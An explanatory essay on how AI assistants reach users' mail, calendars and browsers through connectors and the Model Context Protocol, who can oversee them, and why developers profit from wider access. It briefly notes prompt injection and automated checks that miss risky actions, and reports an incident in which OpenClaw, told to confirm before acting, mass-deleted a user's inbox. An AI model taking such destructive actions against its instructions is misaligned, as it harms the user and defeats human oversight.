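# How commercial incentives shape AI assistants' access to personal data and tools, and the oversight this limits

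## How AI assistants reach personal data and tools

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The assistant answers requests and, when given tools, acts for the user. A chatbot without tools can only write text. If a user asks it to reschedule a meeting, it can draft an email, but the user has to send the email and move the calendar event. An assistant with access to the user's mailbox and calendar can do both itself. The two can run on the same language model and differ only in the software around it.

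Developers often call assistants that act "agents", though the term has no settled definition, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers (*FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, 2026). The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes a more useful distinction between agency and autonomy. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools a system has. Autonomy is the extent to which the developer designed the system to run without the user's involvement. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An assistant with access to a user's whole mailbox has far more agency, but little autonomy if the user insists on approving every message.

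AI assistants gained this kind of access recently. In November 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that assistants use to find and call outside tools and data sources. According to Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, Anthropic designed it for little more than letting Claude's desktop app reach local files and simple tools. In October 2025 Microsoft announced links from its Copilot assistant to Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive (*Copilot on Windows*, 2025). Krebs on Security (2026) dates the release of OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the user's own computer, to November 2025. Claude's Gmail link could at first only search and summarise emails, but an update later let it send them too (Tom's Guide, *Claude can now send Gmail emails*). Meta launched its agent, Muse,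 in September 2026.

### Connectors and permission scopes

A connector is a link that lets an assistant read from or act in another service, such as an email account. The user picks the service in the assistant's settings and signs in to it. The host platform, the company that runs the account (Google, for Gmail), then shows the permissions the assistant requests. If the user agrees, the platform issues the assistant a digital key, which the platform can later revoke, so the assistant does not need the user's password. The permission scope is the set of things the user has authorised the assistant to do in the account, such as read or send mail.

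Users often can't let an assistant read their messages without also letting it send them, though the two permissions could in principle be granted separately. In *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells people who link Google apps to tick every permission on Google's screen. Those who want to share less can connect fewer apps, but they must accept every permission requested for each app they connect. Administrators who approve Outlook for a whole company face the same limit because Microsoft's confirmation screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions, according to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*.

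The assistant's developer adds a second set of controls on top of the scope, and the two are easy to confuse. ChatGPT has up to four settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and, for some individual accounts only, "Allow all actions". These settings determine when ChatGPT stops to ask the user, but they don't change what the Google account would let it do. A user who switches to "Always ask" still has to disconnect the account to withdraw access.

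Google's sign-in screen for Claude mentions permission to send mail. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes a default in Anthropic's own software that stops Claude from sending mail without approval. If that software fails, Google's permission scope will not block the message.

When Gemini reads Gmail, Google is both the host platform and the assistant's developer. Gemini can also draw on a wider range of data. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists photos, search data, contacts' birthdays and payment methods, along with anything the user later adds to those apps. Google may match faces in a user's photo library with locations and times to infer who the user's relatives and friends are and where the user has been.

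### The Model Context Protocol

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer who wanted an assistant to use ten services had to write ten separate integrations. The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) replaces these with a fixed arrangement of a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user talks to. It creates a client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server, a program that offers a service's data and tools, such as "find free time" or "send message".

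The host gives the model a list of tools and their descriptions. When the model's output includes a tool's name and inputs, the host decides whether to run the tool. If it does, the client sends the request to the server, and the host adds the server's reply to the text the model works from next.

The Model Context Protocol specification says, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but adds that the protocol cannot enforce this. Consent therefore depends on the host application, which still works if it doesn't ask the user.

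Anyone can run a server, and Claude users can add one by pasting in its address. Anthropic warns that it has not verified the services behind these custom connectors. The large platforms have begun to run their own servers. Google has opened a test version of one for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat, and introduced usage tiers for agents (Google, 2026, *New: Agent tools and security updates*).

### Control of a browser or a computer

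Some assistants use websites without connectors, by clicking and typing as a person would. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, can work in the user's own Chrome browser, where it has access to every site the user is signed in to. It can also use a remote browser on Google's machines, which keeps running after the user closes their laptop and saves sign-in data for next time. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* states that Spark asks for confirmation before each browsing task and limits itself to sites relevant to the task.

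Even so, browser access makes connectors a weaker limit on what the assistant can reach. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini can use a site even if the user never connected the related app. Declining to connect a travel account therefore doesn't really keep Gemini out of it if the user is signed in to that account in Chrome.

Muse has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser and stored credentials that it can use without seeing. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. OpenClaw, by contrast, can run any command on the user's machine, read and write files, and send messages. In the standard single-user setup, commands run without approval prompts. OpenClaw's *Security* calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".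 Unless the user adds restrictions, OpenClaw can do anything the user's own login allows.

### Memory

Memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps from one session to the next. It is a route to personal data because an assistant that read something last month may not need to read it again. ChatGPT may remember information from one connected app and pass memories on to another. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks the design service Canva for a business flyer. The app can use a stored memory that the user walks dogs for a living.

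According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app does not delete the memories or chats that came from using it, so the user has to find and remove each separately. The third-party guide *OpenClaw* says that OpenClaw stores its memory as plain text files on the user's machine, which makes the files easy to find.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an architect has connected Gmail and Google Calendar to Claude, kept the default settings, and types, "Move my Thursday meeting and tell the client."

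The architect authorised the assistant's access weeks earlier, on Google's sign-in screen. That access covers the whole mailbox and every calendar the architect can see, including those shared by colleagues, and isn't limited to a particular day or client.

Claude calls a calendar tool to list Thursday's events. It finds two, so it uses the attendees' addresses, and perhaps a search of the mailbox, to work out which one involves a client. It then checks when everyone is free. Anthropic says that Claude retrieves the minimum information needed, but the model itself determines what the minimum is. By now it has probably read several of the client's messages. Reading outside text exposes it to prompt injection, in which an assistant wrongly treats words planted in a message, document or web page as an instruction.

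Only two of the tool calls change anything. One updates the event and the other sends the email. Each brings up an approval prompt, a request that the user allow a particular action before the assistant takes it, and the architect approves both. If the architect had switched on Claude's Auto mode, both actions could have gone through without a prompt, subject to an automated action check, in which a second model or classifier allows or blocks an assistant's actions in place of the user. Anthropic says its check can miss risky actions.

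Afterwards, the calendar shows the moved event, the architect's sent mail contains a message, and the client's inbox has a copy that looks as though the architect wrote it. Anthropic's servers store the conversation, along with the mail and calendar data Claude retrieved, until the architect deletes the chat. ChatGPT would keep a similar record and might also save a new memory. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Google does not train its models directly on a Gmail inbox, but if the user's activity setting is on, it does train them on the summaries and excerpts Gemini makes while answering. Google acknowledges that the summary of a short email may be the email itself.

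It may be hard to tell from Google's records which of these actions the architect took personally. For connectors shared by a whole team, Anthropic advises companies to create a dedicated Google account so that Claude's activity appears under a separate identity in Google's audit log. The architect connected a personal login, so Claude's activity does not appear under a separate identity.

### What the main assistants can reach in late 2026

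The table below relies mostly on the developers' own help pages, including Microsoft's page listing Copilot's consumer connectors. The information on Muse's outside partners comes from Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*.

| Assistant | What it can reach | What happens before it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar, Outlook, iCloud Mail and Calendar, Slack, GitHub, some brokerage accounts | Depends on the user's setting; every financial trade needs its own confirmation |
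| Anthropic's Claude | Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar and Docs, Slack, any service with an MCP server | Approval prompt by default; automated check in Auto mode |
| Google's Gemini, with Spark | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, other Google data, websites through a browser | Designed to ask before sending, buying, changing data or submitting forms |
| Microsoft's Copilot (consumer version) | Outlook.com, OneDrive, Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar and Contacts | The uses Microsoft lists are all lookups |
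| Meta's Muse | Meta's apps, Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify, Apple Health, websites through its own browser | Sentinel allows, blocks or asks; the user confirms emails and purchases |
| OpenClaw | Files, programs and commands on the user's computer, the web, chat apps | No approval prompt for commands by default |

Google does not offer Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Nigeria or the United Kingdom, and subscribers who drop its AI Ultra plan lose access to Spark. Meta launched Muse only in the United States, with a free tier that it expects to be enough for most people. Muse's permissions can be unusually narrow. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a user can limit them to one task, one transaction or a period of time.

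### Who could oversee the request

Human oversight is a person's ability to see and understand what an assistant does, and to stop or correct it. The user, the user's employer, the developer, the host platform and a regulator might each oversee the architect's request.

The architect is best placed, because only the architect knows which meeting was meant. What an employer can see depends on the plan it pays for. On ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, authorised administrators may be able to retrieve records of what the assistant asked an app for and what came back. On the cheaper Business plan, OpenAI says, administrators do not automatically see members' private conversations. Employers can also set limits in advance. Anthropic lets the owner of a company account mark each connector action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked, so Claude could be allowed to read the firm's mail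 but not send any. Tracing is harder when many people use assistants. Jason Keirstead, a security executive whom Olvera interviewed, said that for a company with 100,000 employees using assistants through MCP, "your identity traceability is now a total disaster".

The developer usually holds the fullest record because it stores the conversation, but companies differ in whether their staff may see it. Google's human reviewers see some Gemini data. Meta's policy bars the company from accessing users' Muse data, but Meta acknowledged to *WIRED* that no technical barrier keeps it out of the machines, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. In September Meta promised a version, due before the end of 2026, that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. That would improve privacy, but it would also remove Meta as a possible overseer.

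As the host platform, Google can log that Claude read certain messages and changed an event, but it does not see the sentence the architect typed. If Claude works through the architect's browser, Google may see only a signed-in user clicking. A regulator sees none of this as it happens and has to ask one of the other parties for records.

The effect of human review depends on its timing. Approval before an action can prevent a mistake. Monitoring during the action can stop it partway, and Spark allows this by showing its completed, current and planned steps and letting the user take over its remote browser. Review afterwards, for instance through the audit trail that Muse keeps, can only repair the damage, which is possible for a moved calendar event but not for an email the client has already read.

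Users who watch an assistant work also need to be able to stop it from wherever they are. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then saw it mass-delete her inbox. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security, and she had to run to her computer. Google warns Spark users that if a scheduled task runs while they are offline, they may be unable to stop an unintended action.

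An unmonitored interaction is an exchange or action by an assistant that no person reviews, before or after it happens. An interaction checked only by an automated action check is still unmonitored. Ordinary features make such interactions possible. For example, OpenAI lets eligible users create tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives and pause only if an action requires approval. Suppose the architect creates one to answer clients who want to reschedule, sets the mail and calendar accounts to "Allow all actions", and never opens the record. When a client writes at midnight, the assistant moves the meeting and replies in the architect's name, and nobody at the firm reads either message.

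## Why developers profit from access

An assistant costs its developer money each time it runs, because every step of a task uses computing power. Access to a user's accounts helps the developer earn that money back in five ways. It makes the assistant useful enough to pay for, and it allows longer tasks, which use more of what the developer sells. It gives the assistant information that the user would lose by leaving. It helps the developer choose advertisements and arrange purchases, on which the developer can take a commission. It also provides data for training the next model. One Gmail connection can serve all five purposes, though developers differ in which they rely on.

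### Subscriptions and longer tasks

In January 2026 Google began to let AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, draw on users' Gmail and Google Photos, a kind of tailoring it calls Personal Intelligence. Subscribers to the paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans got it first, as Google announced in *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. A subscriber who asks where to eat on an upcoming trip no longer has to type in the hotel's address, because AI Mode can find the booking in Gmail. Selling such features is the least contentious reason for a developer to want access, because people pay for them knowingly.

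Developers earn money from longer tasks because these use more computing. They measure this use in tokens, chunks of text a few characters long. A task with tools uses many tokens because at each step the model processes the conversation so far and the last tool's output. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and that systems of several agents used about 15 times as many as chats. A chatbot without access to a mailbox rarely uses that many tokens.

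The developer's gain depends on how the customer pays. Businesses that pay by the token pay more the longer their tasks run. On a flat monthly plan, a subscriber who runs tasks all day may cost the developer more than the subscription brings in. In April 2025 Anthropic introduced plans at $100 and $200 a month, with five and 20 times the usage allowance of its $20 plan. By July it had announced weekly limits and said that one customer on the $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage. A developer selling flat plans therefore wants tasks to run long enough to get people to upgrade to a more expensive plan, but not much longer. When customers pay by the token, the developer earns nothing while a task waits for approval, which gives it a reason to reduce approval prompts.

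### Switching costs and memory

A switching cost is what a user loses in time, money or stored information by moving to a rival product. The economist Paul Klemperer modelled how switching costs affect prices in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), and he and Joseph Farrell reviewed two decades of later work in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007).

Take a user who pays for one assistant while a rival sells an equally good one. Moving would mean three hours of setting up and re-explaining, which the user values at $20 an hour, so the switching cost is $60. Spread over the year that the user expects to keep the new assistant, it comes to $5 a month. The incumbent can charge up to $5 a month more than its rival before the user gains anything by leaving. If s is the switching cost, T the number of months and d the extra monthly value of the rival's product (zero here), the largest premium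 is:

s/T − d = $60/12 − $0 = $5 a month

If a rival's assistant were worth $3 a month more to the user, that premium would fall to $2. If the two assistants were worth the same, a user who planned two years ahead would tolerate a premium of only $2.50 a month, because the same $60 would be spread over 24 months.

The incumbent can use its advantage to raise its price, show more ads, tighten usage limits or change its privacy terms. A user who would switch only if it saved them $5 a month will also put up with a change they would pay less than $5 a month to avoid.

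Firms anticipate lock-in, so they compete for users before it happens. If each locked-in user is worth an extra $60, a developer can afford to spend up to $60 to win one, through a free tier or a discount. In Klemperer's two-period model, prices start low and rise later, so users' early savings may offset some of their later losses. Farrell and Klemperer concluded that this early competition sometimes makes up for lock-in, but that switching costs more often weaken competition and favour established firms. They also thought these firms probably make their products incompatible more often than is good for buyers.

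The market for assistants in 2026 looks more like the early stage, when prices are low. Many people have not yet chosen an assistant, and a developer that charges new and existing users the same price would deter new users by raising it. Muse's free tier fits this pattern.

Most of the $60 cost of switching comes from what has built up inside the old assistant, such as its memory of the user and the tasks the user has scheduled, and from the user's own habits. Connectors themselves contribute little, since the mail stays with Google and a user can connect Gmail to a different assistant in a few minutes. Access adds to this cost because an assistant that has read a year of someone's mail has far more to remember than one that has only chatted with them.

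Rival developers have tried to make stored memory easier to transfer. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool for importing memory into Claude. The user pastes a prompt written by Anthropic into their old assistant, then pastes the resulting list of facts into Claude. Google added a similar tool to Gemini the same month and also let users upload their exported chat histories. These tools suggest that both companies see a competitor's stored memory as a real obstacle to winning customers.

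The copied prompt is hard to block because it works without the competitor's help. But it moves only what the old assistant writes out, and the user has no easy way to spot what is missing. It doesn't transfer scheduled tasks or bring over colleagues who share the old product at work, and even a legal right to a copy of one's data would not restore either. If importing memory saved $25 of the $60 in the example above, the premium would fall from $5 a month to about $2.90. For a person who mostly chats, the tool might remove nearly all of the premium, but a firm with dozens of automated routines would save much less. A user who switches and forgets to delete the old account also leaves the same personal profile with two companies.

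### Advertising and commissions

Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, describes Google's promise not to use Gmail or Photos for ads as one of its longest-standing privacy promises. The version of Google's *Privacy Policy* that took effect on 16 October 2026 contains an exception to this promise.

The earlier version of Google's privacy policy ruled out personalised ads based on a user's content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares it with the new version, which makes an exception for people who "choose to make data from these services available" to another part of Google that shows personalised ads. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) identifies two related changes. Google now states that Search may process some of the data from Photos, Gmail and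 Drive to personalise content, including ads. Google also used to describe personalised ads as drawing on a user's interests and activity, and has added "personalized content from Google services" to that description.

Google has not begun combing every inbox for ads. For Search to draw on Gmail or Photos at all, the user has to meet these conditions, which Google lists on its help page for connecting apps to Search:

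- be 18 or older and signed in to a personal Google account;
- have the "Web & App Activity" setting on;
- have Search personalisation on;
- press "Connect" next to Google Workspace (for Gmail) or Google Photos, under "Connected Content Apps".

Google also tells Gmail users to turn on a Gmail setting called "Smart features in other Google products" to get more personalised responses. At the January launch, Google offered the connection only to paying subscribers in the United States. According to anoni.net, the supported places included Japan, South Korea and Taiwan by 1 November.

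Connecting Gmail once gives all of Google's Search services access to the mailbox, including Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels and News. A user can't let Maps use a hotel booking without also letting Shopping use it. The policy's new wording includes Drive, but on 1 November users could not yet connect it to Search. It is less clear whether Google can use the data for ads when someone connects Gmail only to the Gemini app. In the wording that anoni.net describes, both Search and Gemini can receive the data, but Google names only Search as using it for ads. Ghedin reads the exception as also covering anything shared with Gemini.

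Google's defence is that connecting apps is entirely voluntary, that advertisers get no access to the inbox, and that it does not personalise ads on sensitive subjects such as health or religion. It also says that ads will not be based "directly" on the inbox or photo library, which leaves room for indirect use. To answer a question, Search makes summaries, excerpts and inferences from the user's mail, and Google states on the help page that "That same info may be used to show you ads". A hotel reservation is valuable to an advertiser because it shows where and when a person is about to spend money. Osmundson (2026) soon explained to advertisers, in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, what the change meant for their campaigns.

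When Google offered the connection in January as a way to get better answers, its policy ruled out ads. Nine months later, the connection subscribers had already made was enough for their mail to influence the ads they see. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, observes that people who are happy for Google to use their information to answer a question may not want it used to choose their ads. They can disconnect, but then they lose the tailored answers. Mehrotra (2026) puts this trade-off in the headline of *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads*. In terms of the switching-cost model, Google has made its product slightly worse for people who dislike such ads and can expect most of them to stay.

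Commissions depend on a different kind of access, the ability to buy things, and have the weakest record so far of the five routes. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation, and charged sellers a fee on each completed purchase. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, said then that it was fair to ask how many shoppers would buy this way. In March 2026 OpenAI stepped back from Instant Checkout and let merchants use their own checkouts.

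### Training data

Google trains its models on summaries and excerpts of connected mail in both Search and Gemini. It also trains on users' questions, the answers they got, and information about how the model produced those answers. Such records are useful for teaching a model to do personal tasks well. Any developer can collect public web pages, but only Google has the record of a person asking for a weekend plan, the emails that shaped the answer, and the person's follow-up correction.

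Google says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in this material before training on it and before human reviewers see a portion of it. Still, it asks people not to connect apps containing "personal or confidential information" that they wouldn't want it to use for training, which most mailboxes would contain. After a user disconnects an app, Google can keep training on any of this material that remains in the user's Search history until the user deletes that too.

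Nobody pays Google for this data, so the revenue comes later, through a better model, and is hard to trace. Developers can also sell access without training on the data. In 2025, when Anthropic began training on the chats of consumers who allow it, the company said it would leave out raw content from connectors unless the user copied it into the conversation.

### OpenAI's 2024 plan and its business since

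An internal OpenAI document, "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", is unusually direct evidence of what the company wanted from access. The US Department of Justice posted it on 23 April 2025 among the exhibits in its antitrust case against Google. The exhibit list, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025), dates the document to 2 December 2024. The public copy is heavily redacted.

OpenAI's staff wrote that they would start turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" in the first half of 2025. Futurism quotes them describing an assistant that "knows you, understands what you care about" and helps with a very wide range of tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*, those tasks included managing calendars, planning holidays and sending emails. OpenAI wanted people to reach ChatGPT through its own apps, by phone and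 email, and through other companies' products such as Apple's Siri. The staff wrote that this would require a search index and "the ability to take actions on the web". BGR's *Leaked Document Reveals ChatGPT's Plans To Build A 'Super-Assistant'* infers that such an assistant would need access to the user's email, messages and calendar.

Under the plan, OpenAI would spend the first half of 2025 getting people to use ChatGPT more, and would then have enough use to test new ways of making money in the second half. This resembles the early stage of Klemperer's model, in which firms invest in customers before earning from them. It doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to lock people in with their own data. The staff wrote of building two "moats", or protections against competitors, to raise daily use, but the redactions hide how. They also listed not relying on ads as an advantage, "giving us flexibility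 on what to build."

OpenAI has since built much of this. In October 2025 it opened ChatGPT to outside apps, starting with companies such as Booking.com, Expedia, Spotify and Zillow. Thompson saw this as an attempt to make ChatGPT the operating system of the future. In his view, a company that has the users can make other companies adapt their products to its platform, because people who spend their time in ChatGPT won't find apps that are missing from it. By late 2026 ChatGPT could also act in users' mail and calendar accounts, as the plan had described.

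In February 2026, fourteen months after the plan, OpenAI changed its position on ads and began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States, for users on the free and cheapest paid tiers. OpenAI said it chose the ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads, and that advertisers could not see any chats.

Most of OpenAI's money still comes from people and companies who pay for its products. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts quarterly revenue at $5.7 billion at the start of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the spring, with more than half from business customers. These figures do not separate out revenue that depends on connected accounts.

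### When access pays the developer but costs society

These are ordinary reasons to build a product, and most of them involve giving people something they want. They become a problem when someone other than the developer bears the harm if something goes wrong.

A developer deciding whether to widen an assistant's access weighs the extra revenue against only the harm that comes back to it as refunds, lawsuits or lost customers. Let R be the extra revenue after running costs, H the total expected harm and k the share of that harm the developer bears. Widening access is profitable for the developer if R is greater than k × H, but it benefits society only if B, the total benefit to everyone, is greater than H. When k is small, the developer can gain while society loses. Arthur Pigou analysed this kind of gap between private and social cost in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920).

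In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a developer has a million users and an assistant that reads only the email threads they select. The developer considers letting it read their whole mailboxes. The change would be worth $4 million a year to users, who would pay the developer $3 million of that. Each year, one user in 10,000 would suffer a leak. Those 100 leaks would cost an average of $60,000 each, or $6 million in total. Most of that harm would fall on people who wrote to the users, such as clients whose contracts were in the mail, and the developer would bear a fifth of it, or $1.2 million.

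| Who | Gain per year | Harm borne per year | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | +$1.8 million |
| Users | $1.0 million | $0.8 million | +$0.2 million |
| People who wrote to the users | none | $4.0 million | −$4.0 million |
| Everyone together | $4.0 million | $6.0 million | −$2.0 million |

The developer and its users both gain, so the users have no reason to refuse, even if they fully understand the risk. The clients lose $4 million and have no say in the decision. With these numbers, the developer would widen access as long as it bore less than half of the harm.

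In practice the share depends heavily on whether anyone can trace a leak to the assistant. Google's records may not show whether the architect or Claude opened a given message, and without that proof a client will struggle to recover anything from the developer. Publicity can increase the share, because a leak that makes the news can cost a well-known company more in lost customers than it cost the victims.

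In this model, assistants can also get too little access. Suppose the harm in the example were only $3.5 million and the developer bore all of it. The change would now benefit society by $500,000, because users value it at $4 million, but the developer would refuse because it collects only $3 million. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause therefore does not by itself produce the right amount of access.

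### Why one firm struggles to hold back alone

Competition can push a developer to widen access even when the developer bears enough of the harm to make the change unprofitable. If the developer in the original example instead bore 60% of the $6 million in harm, or $3.6 million, widening access would bring in $3 million and lose $600,000 overall. A developer with no competitors would not widen access in this case.

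Now suppose the developer has an identical rival, and that if only one of them offers access to the whole mailbox, a tenth of the other's users move to it. Those 100,000 people are each worth $30 a year in profit, or $3 million in total. The table shows the developer's yearly result, ignoring the extra leaks among the users who move.

| | Rival holds back | Rival widens access |
| --- | --- | --- |
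| Developer holds back | $0 | −$3.0 million |
| Developer widens access | +$2.4 million | −$0.6 million |

The developer is better off widening access whether or not its rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both widen access, and each ends up $600,000 a year worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

In OpenAI's 2024 strategy document, staff warned of "powerful incumbents who will leverage their distribution to advantage their own products". Google can offer Gemini to people whose mail it already holds. OpenAI has to persuade those people to connect their mail, and the host platform sets the terms and sometimes charges fees. If OpenAI asked for less access, it would fall further behind.

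AI assistants have gained more access, as the model predicts. Claude, for example, was first able to read email and later to send it. But AI models also became much better at long tasks over the same period, and developers would probably have widened access for that reason alone. The timing therefore doesn't show whether commercial incentives or better AI models led to the wider access.

Some firms advertise their restraint. In February 2026, as OpenAI prepared to test ads, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude ad-free and ran commercials mocking ads in AI assistants. This works as a selling point because anyone can see whether an assistant shows ads. An assistant that reads less of its users' email is harder to sell, because customers notice worse answers immediately but may never learn that the restriction prevented a leak.

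Switching costs also affect how much it costs a developer to limit access. In the example, the developer would hold back if fewer than 20,000 of its million users, or 2%, would leave because of it. When switching is a nuisance, few people leave over one missing feature, so the developer can afford some caution. Memory import tools make switching easier, which protects users from overcharging but also makes it more expensive for a developer to offer less access than its competitors do.

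## Two views of the exchange: useful service or extraction of data

People who agree about why developers want access can still disagree about whether users should give it. Developers and some economists see a service that people choose because it saves them time and money. Privacy campaigners see companies using a service to collect data, much of it about people who never signed up.

### The case for access

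Much of the effort of buying or arranging something goes into tasks such as finding out prices, negotiating, and checking that the other side keeps its word. Economists call the burden of these tasks transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to do this work very cheaply. The title refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who argued in 1937 that transaction costs help explain why firms exist. People will use an agent if it makes better decisions than they would, or if it saves them a lot of effort and decides about as well or even slightly worse.

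Someone who values an hour at $20 won't spend two hours haggling with their internet provider to save $36 a year, because the time is worth $40, and the provider can count on that. If an assistant does the haggling and needs only five minutes of their attention, the cost falls to under $2. A research initiative at MIT gives similar examples in *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, including changing mobile carriers and checking insurance cover. This kind of help could make it easier for customers to leave almost any company except the assistant's own developer.

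Agents might also make some negotiations more equal. A family may buy a home once a decade, from people who sell homes every day. An agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give every user what the economists call "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor".

But an agent can only bargain for someone if it knows what they want. A person selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, schools, safety and a dozen other things, and will struggle to list them all. The buyer has to explain less to an assistant that has read two years of their mail. Some tasks can't start without access to personal data. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes an agent renewing a driving licence, which might need a calendar to book a test, and medical records and bank statements to apply for a disability placard or a fee waiver.

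Defenders of access add that nobody has to grant it. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, by the campaign group Privacy International, examines that claim. OpenAI said that the agent asks for confirmation before "consequential actions" and that users can log out of websites and delete browsing data. It also admitted that letting an agent work directly with people's data "introduces new risks", and left users to decide what to share.

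On this view, a company that abuses its access should have to retreat or lose customers. Microsoft retreated over Recall, a Windows feature it announced in May 2024. Recall took snapshots of the screen every few seconds so that users could search for anything they had seen. Security researchers criticized the design, and the UK's data regulator raised concerns. Microsoft then made Recall opt-in and encrypted the snapshots, as Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* recounts. This is better evidence for the effect of bad publicity than for that of competition, since nothing suggests that customers had left for a rival.

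Users have gained some control over assistants on their phones too. In October 2026 Apple began letting iPhone users stop Siri from reading apps they choose, a change that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had campaigned for (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*). Gemini users on Android can turn off automatic screen reading only for all apps at once (*Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, 2026). Rivals can also sell privacy. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

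In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild asks researchers to compare agents with the people they would help or replace rather than with a near-perfect ideal. He expects consumers to eventually have their own agents, which will deal directly with businesses' agents. He worries that large platforms will shut those consumer agents out and keep the gains.

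Most of this is still a forecast. Shahidi and colleagues write that the agent they describe "does not yet exist, at least in the form being imagined". They leave open whether society gains overall, because a choice that suits each person can still produce a poor result for everyone. One of the five authors works for Amazon.

### The case against standing access

Privacy International agrees that an assistant becomes more useful as it gets access to more data, and finds this alarming. Developers want to remove "friction", which Privacy International argues consists of the user's consent, involvement and knowledge.

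Ordinary apps usually ask for one thing for one reason. Signal, for example, asks for a user's contacts to find out which of them use Signal. An assistant may need any app at any time, so its developer has a reason to ask for everything in advance and keep the permission. The group wants "minimal and momentary access", with no accept-all screens and records detailed enough for users and outsiders to audit. By that standard, an assistant booking a table for Friday could check Friday's calendar but would not get permanent access to all the user's calendars.

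The group also worries about what companies can infer by combining data. Spotify may know that someone is playing a playlist called "depressing songs", and an assistant that can also read the person's messages may work out why. Revoking the assistant's access doesn't necessarily erase that conclusion, because the assistant may have saved it as a memory.

Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* warns that companies can also change the terms after a user has agreed to them, "with a mere software update or a change of policy". Google's new exception for ads fits that warning. So does a change by Apple, which used to say it did not need customers' data to train its models and began asking for it in September 2026. Apple does let users choose, however, between "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now" when they turn on the new Siri, according to reports collected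 in Tsai's *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (2026).

Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, makes the more technical argument that an assistant built into a phone's operating system can get messages without breaking their encryption. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the devices in the conversation can unscramble it. Even Signal can't read it. But the recipient's phone has to display the message as plain text, and the assistant can read the screen just as the owner can.

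Whittaker's usual example, which she used in a Geneva talk included in dig.watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), is an agent arranging dinner with friends. The agent needs access to the calendar to find an evening, the browser to find a restaurant, a credit card to book it and the user's messages to tell the friends. She calls this breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the operating system and the apps, which normally can't see one another's data. An attacker who hijacks the agent could reach all of this data.

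In November 2026 Signal began blocking screenshots on phones to keep these assistants out. The block is on by default on iPhones running iOS 27. On Android it switches on when Signal detects an assistant trying to read the screen, and the Mac app has no equivalent. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, admits that the block is incomplete, since an assistant might read files stored on the device instead. The block also stops people from taking screenshots themselves, and a user who turns it off exposes everyone they talk to. Disappearing messages may survive on the recipient's computer. According to Privacy International, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found in April 2025 that the improved version of Recall still captured them.

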